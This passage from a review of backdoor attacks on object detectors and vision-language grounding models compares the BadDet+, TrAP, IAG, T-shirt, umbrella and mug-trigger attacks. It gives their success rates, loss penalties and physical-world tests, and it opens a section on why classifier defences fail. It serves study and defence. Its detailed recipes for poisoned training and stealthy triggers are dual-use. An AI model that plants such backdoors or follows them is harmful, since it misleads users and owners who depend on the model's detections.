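| Cheng and colleagues, one trigger size | 33% (35.3) | 38% (35.7) | 32% (44.1) |
| Variant, random trigger sizes | 55% (35.5) | 62% (35.1) | 80% (38.5) |

DINO looks by far the easiest to attack by shrinking or deleting boxes, but the attacks that made it miss the most objects also lowered its clean mAP by 9 to 12 points, while FCOS lost at most 4. An owner who knew that DINO normally scores about 50 on MS-COCO would notice the drop.

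Cheng and colleagues' attack was weak partly because the test changed the trigger's size. When Dunnett and colleagues kept the trigger at its training size, the attack hid 51% to 62% of objects. Scaling the trigger to each object lowered those rates by 19 to 24 percentage points. Training with triggers of random sizes removed this gap on all three detectors. It helped most on DINO, where the success rate rose from 32% to 80%.

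### Traffic signs change the order

The detectors ranked differently under the same kinds of attack on the MTSD traffic sign dataset. Dunnett and colleagues left out the background attack because MTSD's image and object sizes vary too much for that attack's settings. They added the YOLOv5 detector and an attack by Doan and colleagues that pastes extra objects with triggers into the training images. In each cell, the left number is for triggers at set heights on the sign, and the right number is for triggers at random positions.

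| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes shrunk | 62% / 33% | 4% / 0% | 28% / 8% | 65% / 23% |
| Boxes deleted | 59% / 28% | 4% / 4% | 94% / 87% | 65% / 17% |
| Objects pasted | 13% / 7% | 13% / 4% | 64% / 57% | 54% / 50% |

With shrunken boxes, DINO went from the easiest target on MS-COCO to the second hardest, FCOS went from the hardest to nearly the easiest, and Faster R-CNN became almost immune. The pasting attack worked moderately well on DINO and YOLOv5, but pasting at fixed positions reduced clean mAP by 18 points for DINO and 15 for YOLOv5.

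The experiments on the two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Dunnett and colleagues used a version of MTSD without the images that contain "other-sign", which has about 2,500 training images, while MS-COCO has 118,000. The detectors started from weights trained on MS-COCO where these were available, and the triggers were in different places. DINO's results on signs are particularly odd, since deleting a box hid 94% of the signs and shrinking it hid only 28%. A shrunken box keeps its class label, so DINO still has to match a prediction to it, which might preserve its ability to recognise the sign. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because shrinking worked as well as deleting on MS-COCO.

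### What the designs might explain

Dunnett and colleagues offer explanations based on how each detector trains, but they did not test these explanations by changing one component at a time. The explanations below are therefore conjecture, though they fit some of the results.

The main proposed explanation for why some detectors are easier to backdoor is the number of predictions they match to each object. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match many overlapping predictions to the same car, and a misclassification attack has to change the label of all of them. If one keeps the label "car", the detector may report it alongside the false label. DINO matches only one prediction to the car, so the training signal from a false label is concentrated on that prediction.

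Results for the regional misclassification attack from *BadDet* partly support this. On traffic signs, Faster R-CNN still detected 86% of triggered objects as their true class and FCOS 34%, compared with 6% for DINO and 3% for YOLOv5. On MS-COCO, however, the figure was higher for DINO (58%) than for Faster R-CNN (45%).

FCOS and DINO are the most useful pair to compare, because both score classes independently and use focal loss, which gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right. DINO kept fewer true labels than FCOS on both datasets, as the matching explanation predicts. But unlike FCOS, DINO is also a transformer, which may account for the difference. A cleaner test would compare attacks on FCOS with attacks on a version of it that matches one prediction to each object.

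The loss function may explain YOLOv5's result better than matching does. YOLOv5 uses ordinary binary cross-entropy, without focal loss's reduced weights. If the attacker has relabelled a car as a person and the detector still gives "car" a probability of 0.2, focal loss with its usual setting multiplies the error on that score by 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 0.04, while YOLOv5's loss counts it in full. Training therefore pushes YOLOv5 harder to lower the true label's remaining score. DINO also removed most true labels from traffic signs, despite using focal loss, so the loss function can't be the only factor.

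Softmax does not seem to reliably prevent double labels. Faster R-CNN, which uses softmax to make the classes compete, had the fewest double labels of the three detectors on MS-COCO but the most of the four on traffic signs. This may be because softmax only makes classes compete within a single candidate box. Two neighbouring candidates around the same car can still have different labels, and NMS keeps both if it handles each class separately.

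For disappearance attacks, Dunnett and colleagues point to the huge number of background predictions in every detector. Deleting a box from the training labels adds only a few more, which affect training much less than a false label does. This could explain why disappearance is generally harder than misclassification, but not why disappearance worked so well on DINO. DINO may be easier because it has already learned to leave all but one of the predictions around an object empty, so the attacker only has to suppress the last one.

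Ma and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN's random sample of background candidates often leaves out the triggered object, which could explain why the detector resisted the attacks on traffic signs. But it samples the same way on MS-COCO, where the attacks hid about 40% of objects.

### How far a trigger reaches in DETR

Transformers might be more vulnerable to attacks in which one trigger affects the whole image, because their attention layers share information between distant regions. The global misclassification attack succeeded on 85% of objects with DETR in *DETOUR* and on 47% with Faster R-CNN in *BadDet*. Both teams poisoned 30% of MS-COCO images and put a patch about 50 pixels wide in the top left corner. The comparison is loose because only the attacker in *DETOUR* controls training.

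In a smaller experiment on VOC, *DETOUR* reports an average success rate of 83% when the patch stayed close to its training position, but 6% over the whole image. Alternating between two positions during training raised the whole-image average to 17–47%, depending on the positions.

The trigger's size also mattered. A detector trained with a 50-pixel patch responded to it 87% of the time, but the rate fell to about 70% when the patch was 100 pixels wide and to less than 10% when it was 10 pixels wide. Attention may carry the trigger's effect across the image, but DETR doesn't automatically recognise the trigger at a new place or size.

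### Why more poisoned images don't solve the problem

Dunnett and colleagues tested whether an attacker could overcome these differences by poisoning more of the data. They used MTSD and placed the triggers at random positions.

Shrinking or deleting more boxes hid more signs, but clean mAP fell too. On FCOS, these attacks improved at poisoning rates above 25% but never came close to the results of an attacker who controls training. Pasting in more objects made almost no difference. For misclassification, *BadDet* replaced the true labels well on DINO and YOLOv5 once the rate exceeded 50%. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, double labels remained even at 100%.

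The evidence suggests that poisoned data alone is unreliable for disappearance attacks when the trigger is small and has to hide objects of any class. Dunnett and colleagues tested only such triggers, so their conclusion that poisoned data alone is not enough for disappearance attacks is too broad. Chan and colleagues hid 80% of people from Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO with a trigger 29 pixels wide. Ma and colleagues hid people from YOLOv4 in about 90% of video frames with only 20 poisoned images. Their trigger was a T-shirt, which covers far more of a person than a square a tenth as wide as the person does.

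### BadDet+ adds a penalty for recognising the object

Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, BadDet+, changes the loss function as well as the data. It uses the penalty from the previous section, which grows when the detector recognises a triggered object as what it really is. Added up over a whole image, the penalty is:

P = Σ −log[1 − σ(z<sub>ij</sub> − τ)]

The sum covers every pair of a triggered object i and a predicted box j whose IoU exceeds a threshold ρ, and z<sub>ij</sub> is the raw score box j gives to the true class of object i. As before, τ is a threshold and σ turns a raw score into a number between 0 and 1.

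The total training loss is L = L<sub>det</sub> + λP, where L<sub>det</sub> is the detector's ordinary loss and λ weights the penalty P. If no object in an image has a trigger, P is zero and training proceeds as usual.

Suppose τ is 0 and a box around a triggered car has a "car" score. The penalty is 3.05 at a score of 3 but only 0.05 at a score of −3, so training pushes the score down strongly at first and then almost stops. Dunnett and colleagues call this a log-barrier because the penalty grows without limit as σ approaches 1. At high scores, though, the penalty rises by only about one for each extra point of raw score.

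Every overlapping box adds to the sum, which deals with the problem of many predictions per object.

Faster R-CNN needs a different score because its softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes. The formula replaces z<sub>ij</sub> with the true class's score minus log Σe<sup>z<sub>c</sub></sup>, summed over all the other classes. If a box scores 4 for "car", 2 for "person" and 1 for background, the result is 4 − log(e<sup>2</sup> + e<sup>1</sup>), or about 1.7, which corresponds to a softmax probability of 84% for "car". Training can reduce the penalty either by lowering the "car" score or by raising another one.

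The table shows results with half of the training images poisoned. On MTSD, the triggers were at fixed positions. Clean mAP is for the disappearance version, and the score in brackets is for a detector without a backdoor.

| Dataset and detector | ASR, disappearance | ASR, misclassification | TDR, misclassification | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, FCOS | 97.0% | 99.3% | 2.8% | 38.0 (39.2) |
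| MS-COCO, Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 99.5% | 3.2% | 36.1 (37.0) |
| MS-COCO, DINO | 97.6% | 97.3% | 1.5% | 44.4 (50.4) |
| MTSD, FCOS | 93.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 56.4 (58.5) |
| MTSD, Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 97.8% | 4.1% | 54.0 (55.3) |
| MTSD, DINO | 97.8% | 95.7% | 2.0% | 53.2 (59.3) |
| MTSD, YOLOv5 | 92.9% | 92.0% | 7.5% | 57.2 (60.9) |

With this penalty, the designs differ very little. On MS-COCO, the disappearance rates of the three detectors were within two percentage points of each other, whereas shrinking boxes gave rates from 29% to 98%. The low TDR means the misclassification attack now replaces the true label instead of adding a second one. With triggers at random positions on MTSD, disappearance rates were lower but still between 84% and 92%.

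When placed at random positions, the blue square hid fewer signs from FCOS (84%) than the green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares did (93% to 96%).

YOLOv5 is the exception. On traffic signs, plain BadDet had a higher ASR for misclassification than BadDet+ (96.6% against 92.0%) and a lower TDR (3.1% against 7.5%). Dunnett and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's ordinary loss already suppresses the true class so strongly that BadDet+'s penalty pushes the detector's scores to extremes and makes it overfit. To balance the attack against clean accuracy, they had to cut λ to 0.001 for YOLOv5, compared with 1 for the other detectors. The penalty still raised the success rate of disappearance attacks on YOLOv5 from 65% to 93%.

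They also argue mathematically that the penalty leaves clean predictions almost unchanged, assuming that the features a detector extracts from the trigger are unrelated to those it extracts from ordinary objects. DINO lost about 6 points of clean mAP on both datasets, so the assumption may hold less well for DINO, or the extra training may have harmed it in some other way. Running the same extra training on clean images would distinguish these explanations.

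### What the stronger attacker changes

BadDet+ requires control of the training code because poisoned images alone can't add its penalty. Its results therefore don't apply to an owner who trains a detector in-house on images from an untrusted source. The choice of detector can still matter for that owner. After the attacker shrank or deleted boxes, Faster R-CNN missed only about 4% of triggered signs, while YOLOv5 missed 65%. But Faster R-CNN missed about 40% of objects on MS-COCO, so its result on signs is a poor reason to choose it for other images.

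The choice of design gives little protection to an owner who buys or downloads a trained detector, because the attacker can adjust the loss to suit whichever detector the owner wants. In the worst case, this adds 12 minutes per pass through MS-COCO, which whoever runs the training could easily hide.

The comparison with older attacks is somewhat uneven, because BadDet+ poisons 50% of the images while the other attacks use the default rates from their original papers. The tests at different poisoning rates partly address this, since the penalty lowered the TDR faster than extra poisoning did in *BadDet*. But BadDet+ also needs a lot of poisoned data. In these tests, its success rose steadily as the rate went from 1% to 30% and peaked between 30% and 75%. An attacker who controls training can easily poison that many images, because the owner never has to see them.

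### Detectors that look for named objects

The detectors above recognise a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes a text prompt such as "cat. dog. horse." and looks for those objects, including kinds that had no labelled boxes in its training data. Grounding DINO, for example, processes the image and the prompt with separate encoders, combines their outputs, and scores each box by how well it matches each word.

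Open-vocabulary detectors are trained on enormous collections of images and text, which would be difficult to poison. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) instead attack the stage at which a customer adapts a finished model. The customer has a few hundred labelled images and hires a contractor to tune the detector to them. The contractor uses prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

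Their attack, TrAP, trains such vectors for both encoders:

- On the image side, it adds 50 vectors to the input of each transformer layer.
- On the text side, it puts four vectors in front of every class name, and a small network adjusts them to suit the image.

The attack also trains the trigger, which starts as a random patch in the centre of an object's box. The loss is the sum of the detector's error on clean images and its error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's annotations for the triggered ones. The patch is a fifth of the box's width and height for the first ten passes through the data, because a large patch is easier to learn, and a tenth for the last five. In total, the attack trains about 200,000 parameters, less than 1% of the number that ordinary fine-tuning would change.

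Raj and Arora tested misclassification on six small datasets. The numbers of classes and images come from the longer 2025 version of *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*.

| Dataset | Classes | Validation images | Clean mAP before tuning | Clean mAP with backdoor | mAP on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 5 | 250 | 61.5 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 79% |
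| Aquarium | 7 | 127 | 28.3 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 88% |
| Aerial drone | 5 | 15 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 83% |
| Shellfish | 3 | 116 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 16.5 | 75% |
| Thermal | 2 | 41 | 54.2 | 78.2 | 55.0 | 92% |
| Mushrooms | 2 | 5 | 65.8 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 100% |

The customer gets a detector that works better than the original on clean images, so they have little reason to suspect it. Tuning without a backdoor would have improved it too. On Vehicles, tuning only the text side without a backdoor gave an mAP of 66.8, about 2 points higher than with the backdoor.

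The highest success rates are the least convincing. Mushrooms has only five validation images and two classes, and only objects of one class had triggers. If the detector had stopped recognising that class, its average precision would have been zero, and the mean of the two classes could not have exceeded 50. The mean was 82.3, so the detector must often have reported the true class along with the false one. Thermal also has two classes, and its mean of 55.0 shows the same problem to a lesser degree.

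Nearly every disappearance attack had an ASR of 100%, even those that had plainly failed. Tuning only the text side on Vehicles gave an ASR of 100%, yet average precision for buses was 78.6 with or without the trigger. Raj and Arora explain that a detector can score this high by suppressing an object class whether or not a trigger is present. They therefore also require average precision to fall by at least half on triggered images and to exceed the original detector's on clean ones. TrAP met both conditions on five of the six datasets. On Vehicles, average precision for buses fell from 83.5 to 6.8.

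The 2025 version adds a generation attack on Vehicles, which succeeded for 94% of triggers, and compares text and image tuning on a second detector, GLIP. On Vehicles, Grounding DINO misclassified 8% of triggered objects when only the text side was tuned and 64% when only the image side was tuned. With GLIP, the figures were 77% and 90%. The text side can therefore be much easier to backdoor in one open-vocabulary detector than in another, although the two detectors also used different methods of text tuning.

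### A backdoor tied to a word

Text prompts make this kind of backdoor fragile in a new way. Raj and Arora trained the Vehicles detector to label triggered objects "bus", then changed that word in the prompt.

| Word in the prompt | ASR | Clean mAP | mAP on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 79% | 64.9 | 15.1 |
| Buses | 71% | 64.0 | 24.3 |
| Omnibus | 49% | 63.5 | 30.3 |
| A Bus | 4% | 62.9 | 29.4 |

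Adding an article almost eliminated the false buses and lowered clean mAP by 2 points. But mAP on triggered images was still less than half its clean value, so the trigger still made the detector miss or mislabel objects. Raj and Arora think the backdoor has overfitted to one word and that an attacker could fix this by training with several wordings.

It is also unclear how much of TrAP's success comes from the backdoor and how much from the trained patch, which may exploit weaknesses that Grounding DINO already had. The success rate on Vehicles was 79% with the trained patch and 48% with a plain chessboard as the trigger. Testing the trained patch on a detector tuned without the backdoor would show how well the patch works on its own.

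### Models that answer with coordinates

General vision-language models can also locate objects. When a user asks for "the boy on the left", the model writes out the coordinates of a box. In *IAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that makes such a model return an object the attacker chose instead. They worry that software agents that operate websites might click on an advertisement instead of the button the user wanted.

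The attacker fine-tunes the model while training a second network, then publishes the model. The second network takes an image and a description of the attacker's object and produces a faint pattern to add to the image. The pattern differs for each image and object, much as AnywhereDoor's trigger differs for each kind of error. Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data and tested three models. The table shows how often each model returned the attacker's object.

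| Images | LLaVA | InternVL | Ferret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (RefCOCO) | 58.9% | 66.9% | 48.9% |
| Everyday photographs (Flickr30k Entities) | 40.0% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Web pages (ShowUI) | 25.7% | 32.3% | 34.7% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 points. The success rates are lower than those for ordinary detectors, which Li and colleagues attribute to the many objects and descriptions that the model has not seen in training. The attacker's task is also harder because the attack has to direct the model to any object the attacker describes, and a web page may contain hundreds, whereas BadDet+ only has to produce one fixed error.

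To check whether the pattern would work without a backdoor, they trained only the pattern generator and left the model unchanged. The attack then succeeded 4% to 18% of the time on these datasets, so most of its success depends on the altered model.

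## Do the attacks work with real objects and cameras?

Attacks triggered by large everyday objects, such as a T-shirt or an umbrella, have worked on more than 95% of video frames in several staged trials. Small stickers on traffic signs are less reliable triggers. When Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on digitally added stickers and tested them on real ones, the disappearance rate of their BadDet+ attack fell from 93–98% to 60–85%.

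### What a camera does to a trigger

A digital trigger reaches the detector exactly as the attacker drew it. The attacker has to print or buy a physical trigger and place it in front of a camera, where its appearance changes with distance, viewing angle, light and movement.

Distance matters most for small triggers. An object's width in pixels is roughly f × W/d, where W is its real width, d is its distance from the camera, and f is a constant that depends on the lens and resolution. If f is 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans 75 pixels at 10 metres and 15 pixels at 50 metres. A sticker a tenth as wide spans 7.5 pixels at 10 metres and 1.5 pixels at 50 metres.

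Dunnett and colleagues discard digital triggers smaller than 4 pixels, and this sticker would appear smaller than that from more than about 19 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 19 metres in 1.4 seconds, so its detector would probably have reported the sign in many frames before the car came that close. A T-shirt 50 centimetres wide would still span 4 pixels at 125 metres.

The detector's processing removes more detail. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 416 leaves a 9-pixel sticker only 2 pixels wide, and the network's layers then reduce the resolution further. According to *DETOUR*, very small triggers often get lost in this step, while very large ones interfere with normal detection.

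A traffic-sign classifier usually receives a picture cropped to the sign and scaled to a standard size. The sticker therefore covers a tenth of the picture's width whether the sign was near or far, although a distant sticker is blurrier. A detector receives a picture of the whole street and has to recognise the same sticker at many sizes. Detectors such as YOLOv3 also use separate output grids for small and large objects, so the backdoor may have to work in several parts of the network.

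Changes in angle, distance and light also weaken adversarial patches, but a backdoor attacker can train the detector on photographs of the trigger taken in many conditions.

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, from the MACAB team, tests a disappearance attack on video. The trigger is a blue T-shirt bought online for about $3.50. The team first reported the attack in 2022, on three one-stage detectors, and added Faster R-CNN in the 2025 version.

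Ma and colleagues used 552 photographs to build the poisoned training set and tested the detectors on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. Lighting, distance, angle and crowd size vary across the videos, and the shirt creases as its wearer moves. The success rate depends on the detector and on what the attacker controls.

| Attacker's position | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies data or trains the model | YOLOv3, YOLOv4, CenterNet | Average ASR above 98% in nearly all of six general scenarios |
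| Supplies data only | Faster R-CNN | Unsatisfactory, even with 3% of images poisoned |
| Trains the model | Faster R-CNN | Average ASR of up to 94% |
| Publishes a pretrained model | CenterNet | Average ASR of 78% |

For Faster R-CNN, Ma and colleagues kept the same poisoned data but changed the loss function. The 78% result may not apply to a user who retrains a downloaded model on clean images, because Ma and colleagues write that the attacker can also manipulate the retraining data.

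Distance and lighting affected the attack most, since they determine how clearly the camera captures the shirt. The attacker doesn't have to wear it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would overlook a company's staff because their uniform is the trigger.

They also tested shirts of the same style in other colours, to check whether those would activate the backdoor by accident. They say that *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), an earlier study of a T-shirt trigger on YOLOv5, did not include this check. The earlier study also filmed mostly one person at a time and published only selected frames.

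The 11,800 frames come from videos of 19 short scenes, which average about 620 frames each, or 20 seconds at 30 frames per second. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent tests.

A success rate per frame also doesn't show whether the wearer would escape notice. If the attack works in 98% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames per second would still report the wearer about six times in ten seconds. A security camera that raises an alarm after a single detection would catch the wearer, but one that needs several in a row might not.

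### Small stickers on real traffic signs

Doan and colleagues filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones, with physical triggers in the scenes. They found that attacks trained with digital triggers, such as those in *BadDet*, worked poorly with physical triggers.

Dunnett and colleagues' own method, MORPHING, pastes extra objects into training images, as described in the previous section. These objects come from photographs that include real triggers, so the detector learns what the trigger looks like through a camera. They point out that the attacker therefore needs both a separate collection of such photographs and training scenes with enough free space.

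The project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset* (2024), has clips in which stop, give-way and T-junction signs disappear from the detector's output when the trigger is present. In other clips by Doan and colleagues, the detector labels an 80 km/h sign as 110 km/h and cars as motorcycles. The clips show that these errors can happen on real roads, but we would need success rates to judge how often.

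Dunnett and colleagues tested their MTSD-trained detectors on PTSD, the traffic-sign part of the same team's data, with a real blue square at matching positions. The table shows the share of triggered signs each detector missed, first with digital triggers and then with real ones.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | 94% → 60% | 95% → 62% | 98% → 85% | 93% → 66% |
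| Boxes shrunk | 62% → 15% | 4% → 1% | 28% → 27% | 65% → 38% |
| Boxes deleted | 59% → 15% | 4% → 1% | 94% → 70% | 65% → 36% |
| MORPHING | 13% → 15% | 13% → 8% | 64% → 55% | 54% → 51% |

MORPHING never lost more than 10 percentage points, as expected, since it trains on photographs of real triggers. But it was weak against FCOS and Faster R-CNN even with digital triggers. BadDet+ hid more real signs from each of the four detectors than MORPHING did, though it requires the attacker to control training.

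The detectors may have missed some of the signs through ordinary error. Such errors probably matter little for Faster R-CNN, which missed only about 1% of the real signs when the weaker attacks failed. But YOLOv5 missed at least 20% under every attack Dunnett and colleagues tried. A clean YOLOv5's miss rate on the same signs would show how much of the backdoored model's 66% is due to the backdoor.

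Training BadDet+ with the square at random positions raised the share of real signs that vanished by only one to three points on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, and lowered it from 85% to 77% on DINO. The fixed training position therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. The printed colour, the light, the camera or differences between the signs in the two datasets could each contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

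Misclassification attacks seem to carry over to real signs better only if one ignores whether the detector also still reports the true class. Each cell below gives the number for digital triggers first, then the number for real ones.

| Detector | BadDet, ASR | BadDet, TDR | BadDet+, ASR | BadDet+, TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93% → 80% | 34% → 81% | 96% → 85% | 7% → 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96% → 94% | 86% → 99% | 98% → 90% | 4% → 27% |
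| DINO | 94% → 80% | 6% → 22% | 96% → 82% | 2% → 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 97% → 82% | 3% → 22% | 92% → 68% | 8% → 31% |

With *BadDet*'s attack on Faster R-CNN, the false label appeared on 94% of the real signs and the true label on 99%, so nearly all had both. True labels became more common in every row. A real sticker often still triggers the false label but is too weak to suppress the true one.

These results complicate Doan and colleagues' finding. MORPHING's ASR for misclassification rose on real signs for all four detectors, for example from 60% to 77% on FCOS. But the *BadDet* attack, trained only on digital triggers, still had a higher ASR on real signs in every case. Digital training therefore transferred poorly to real signs for most disappearance attacks and fairly well for misclassification, if one ignores the true labels. The MORPHING figures come from Dunnett and colleagues' re-run,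 so different settings may explain part of the disagreement.

### A person under an umbrella

A sticker or shirt used as a trigger depends on its colours and pattern, which look different in strong sunlight or from the side. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, avoid this problem by using the positions of two objects as the trigger. In their experiments, a person holds an umbrella overhead. Lin and colleagues used the same scene in 2020, but Zhao and colleagues define it more precisely and test it on video.

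They define the trigger by comparing the boxes around the person and the umbrella:

- The top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box.
- The left edge of the person's box lies within the umbrella's width.
- The right edge does too.

Any person and umbrella that meet these conditions activate the backdoor. To choose a pair of classes, the attacker scores each candidate by adding the average IoU of its object pairs to the share of them that overlap. For example, if 80% of person–umbrella pairs overlapped and their average IoU was 0.2, the score would be 1.0. A high score means the two objects often appear close together, which gives the attacker more images to poison.

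The attacker changes only labels. In the 1,779 MS-COCO training images that meet the conditions (1.5% of the total), the attacker either relabels the person as a stop sign or deletes the person's box. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the data with default settings and filmed nine test videos with an iPhone 13. Six vary the light, viewing angle and distance, from 1 to 17 metres. In the other three, the person moves the umbrella in and out of the trigger position.

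| Test | YOLOv3, misclassified | YOLOv3, missed | YOLOv8, misclassified | YOLOv8, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing light, angle and distance | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Umbrella moving, conditions met | 98.0% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Umbrella moving, conditions not met | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

In the last row, which serves as a control, the umbrella was out of position and the detectors rarely missed or mislabelled the person. The errors in the other rows are therefore not simply due to an umbrella being in view. Most mistakes occurred when the boxes narrowly met or narrowly missed the conditions. With a second umbrella, YOLOv8 labelled the person a stop sign in 11% of the frames that should not have activated the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a larger umbrella.

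The detector can also get both objects wrong at once. YOLOv3 labelled the person a stop sign and the umbrella a boat in almost every triggered frame, and got both wrong in 95.4% of those frames.

Zhao and colleagues compared two of YOLOv3's output grids to see where the backdoor works inside the detector. The 40-by-40 grid responded to the trigger, but the finer 80-by-80 grid did not. They think each cell of the finer grid covers too little of the image to include both the person and the umbrella. This suggests that the detector uses the two objects together.

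The 17,100 frames amount to less than five minutes of footage at 60 frames per second, and the three videos with a moving umbrella feature only two people and two umbrellas. The trigger has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' combinations of categories, since anyone who holds an umbrella overhead activates it. People would soon notice a detector that missed most pedestrians on a rainy day. A rarer arrangement would reduce this risk, but the attack became reliable only when more than 0.9% of the training images contained the trigger.

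*Phantom* (2026) also uses interactions between objects as triggers and exploits NMS. In principle, a false box with a high enough score can make NMS delete the correct box beside it. *Phantom* reports that its attack can mislabel, misplace, invent or hide objects, and that it works in physical environments.

### A mug from many angles

*DETOUR* uses a single object as the trigger but trains the detector to recognise it at different angles, sizes and positions. The researchers photographed a mug from different angles, then resized a randomly chosen view and pasted it at a random position in each poisoned MS-COCO image. The random placement was meant to stop the backdoor from depending on the trigger's position, which happens with a fixed patch.

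The table shows success rates on the transformer detector DETR, averaged over positions across the whole image. The plain patch was always in the top left corner during training.

| Attack | Plain patch, 50 pixels | Mug, 50 pixels | Mug, 70 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 27% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Disappearance | 16% | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| Global misclassification | 4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |

The improvement is large, but these tests also used pasted mugs. The tests varied the mug's angle, size and position but didn't change the scene's lighting or add motion blur. The test views appear to come from the same set as the training views, so the results may not hold for new angles.

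The range of sizes is also narrow. With the camera from the earlier example, a mug 8 centimetres wide would span 50 pixels at 1.6 metres but only 8 pixels at 10 metres, so the results at 50 and 70 pixels are weak evidence of what would happen with a mug across a street. A larger object would span more pixels at the same distance, and *Detector Collapse* has already used a basketball.

### Heat and laser light

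Cameras that record heat need different triggers, because a printed pattern may be invisible to them. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) uses temperature as a trigger and examines how the trigger's temperature, size, material and concealment affect the attack. It reports success rates of up to 98.21% on digital data and up to 98.38% with a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park. These are the best results, so the average success rates may differ between the two settings.

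LiDAR sensors measure distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker can add points to a digital scan as if a new object were there, but a real object may reflect the laser differently. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues argue in *MOBA* that digital triggers often fail on real LiDAR because they ignore how materials reflect light. The attacker therefore has to choose the trigger's material as well as its shape.

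### Invisible triggers need access to the image

An attack that works through a camera needs a trigger the camera can capture. Other attacks hide the trigger from people by changing pixel values only slightly. Zhao and colleagues mention a 2024 attack by Shin that uses a mask to make the trigger imperceptible, and AnywhereDoor adds a faint pattern to the whole image.

Such attacks usually require the attacker to edit the image after the camera records it and before the detector processes it. Someone who uploads their own pictures to an automated content filter can do this easily, but a pedestrian in front of a car would first have to break into the car's systems. With that access, they could probably cause errors without a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues note that AnywhereDoor comes with no practical plan for deployment.

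Faint triggers can also produce misleading results. In *DETOUR*'s tests of global misclassification, some faint patterns seemed to work wherever they appeared in the image because the detectors had become biased towards the attacker's label, even when no trigger was present. These detectors had not learned the pattern, and they labelled only 40% to 60% of objects correctly on clean images, compared with over 90% for a detector trained with a clearly visible patch.

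### Staged scenes and deployed systems

The success rates on filmed people and signs all come from scenes that researchers arranged. Ma and colleagues recruited student volunteers, Zhao and colleagues chose the people and umbrellas, and Doan and colleagues filmed from moving cars but supplied the triggers themselves. Dunnett and colleagues ran new tests of the attacks on real signs, but they reused Doan and colleagues' data, so the scenes are not independent.

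Ma, Zhao, Dunnett and their colleagues also tested detectors that they had backdoored themselves, not commercial products. Their results show what a backdoored detector does when a trigger comes into view, but not how likely an attacker is to get poisoned data or weights into a product, or whether the rest of the system would correct the error. A car might use earlier frames or a map to locate a stop sign, or another sensor to detect a pedestrian. Testing the attack on a complete vehicle would show how often a missed detection causes the car to fail to stop.

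## Why do defences built for classifiers fail here, and what replaces them?

Most backdoor defences were built for classifiers and assume that the model gives each image one label, the attacker wants one particular class, and the trigger is a pattern of pixels. But detectors and annotation models give many outputs per image, an attacker may want the model to miss an object rather than misclassify it, and the trigger can be a combination of objects, such as a person next to a car.

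Newer defences for detectors avoid some of these assumptions, but nobody has shown that any of them handles every known attack. For image annotation models, checking the training labels looks more promising than checking the model, though nobody appears to have tested this against a backdoor.

| Assumption | How defences use it | Annotators | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per image | Measure how much a single prediction varies | Each image has a separate answer for every category | Each image has a varying number of boxes |
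| One target class | Search for a class that is unusually easy to produce | A disappearance attack produces a "no" | A disappearance attack produces no box |
| A trigger made of pixels | Search for a pattern or damage it | Label-only attacks use combinations of objects | The assumption holds for patches, but not for a person under an umbrella |

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a defence for classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign a given class to any image, and repeats this for every class. The patch usually has to be large because it must outweigh the rest of the image. But if an attacker has trained the classifier to output "speed limit" whenever an image contains a small yellow square, a small patch is enough for that class, and its unusually small size reveals the backdoor.

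To look for a trigger in a classifier with 80 classes, the defender runs 80 searches, one for each target class. On a detector, the defender may also have to consider which class the trigger changes, which makes 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs of source and target classes, and where the patch sits relative to the object. A disappearance attack has no target class, so the defender has to search for a patch that removes boxes.

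A label-only attack on an annotator uses no patch, so Chen and colleagues ruled out trigger reconstruction without running it. They are probably right about searches for small patches. Even if a search found a patch that hides traffic lights from the annotator, it would not be clear evidence of a backdoor, because such a patch may also exist for an honestly trained annotator.

### Blending images with STRIP

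STRIP tests each incoming image rather than the model. The defender blends the image with many clean ones and records the label the classifier gives each blend. Blending an ordinary picture of a car with a cat, a boat or a house often changes the label, but a trigger that survives the blending keeps producing the attacker's label.

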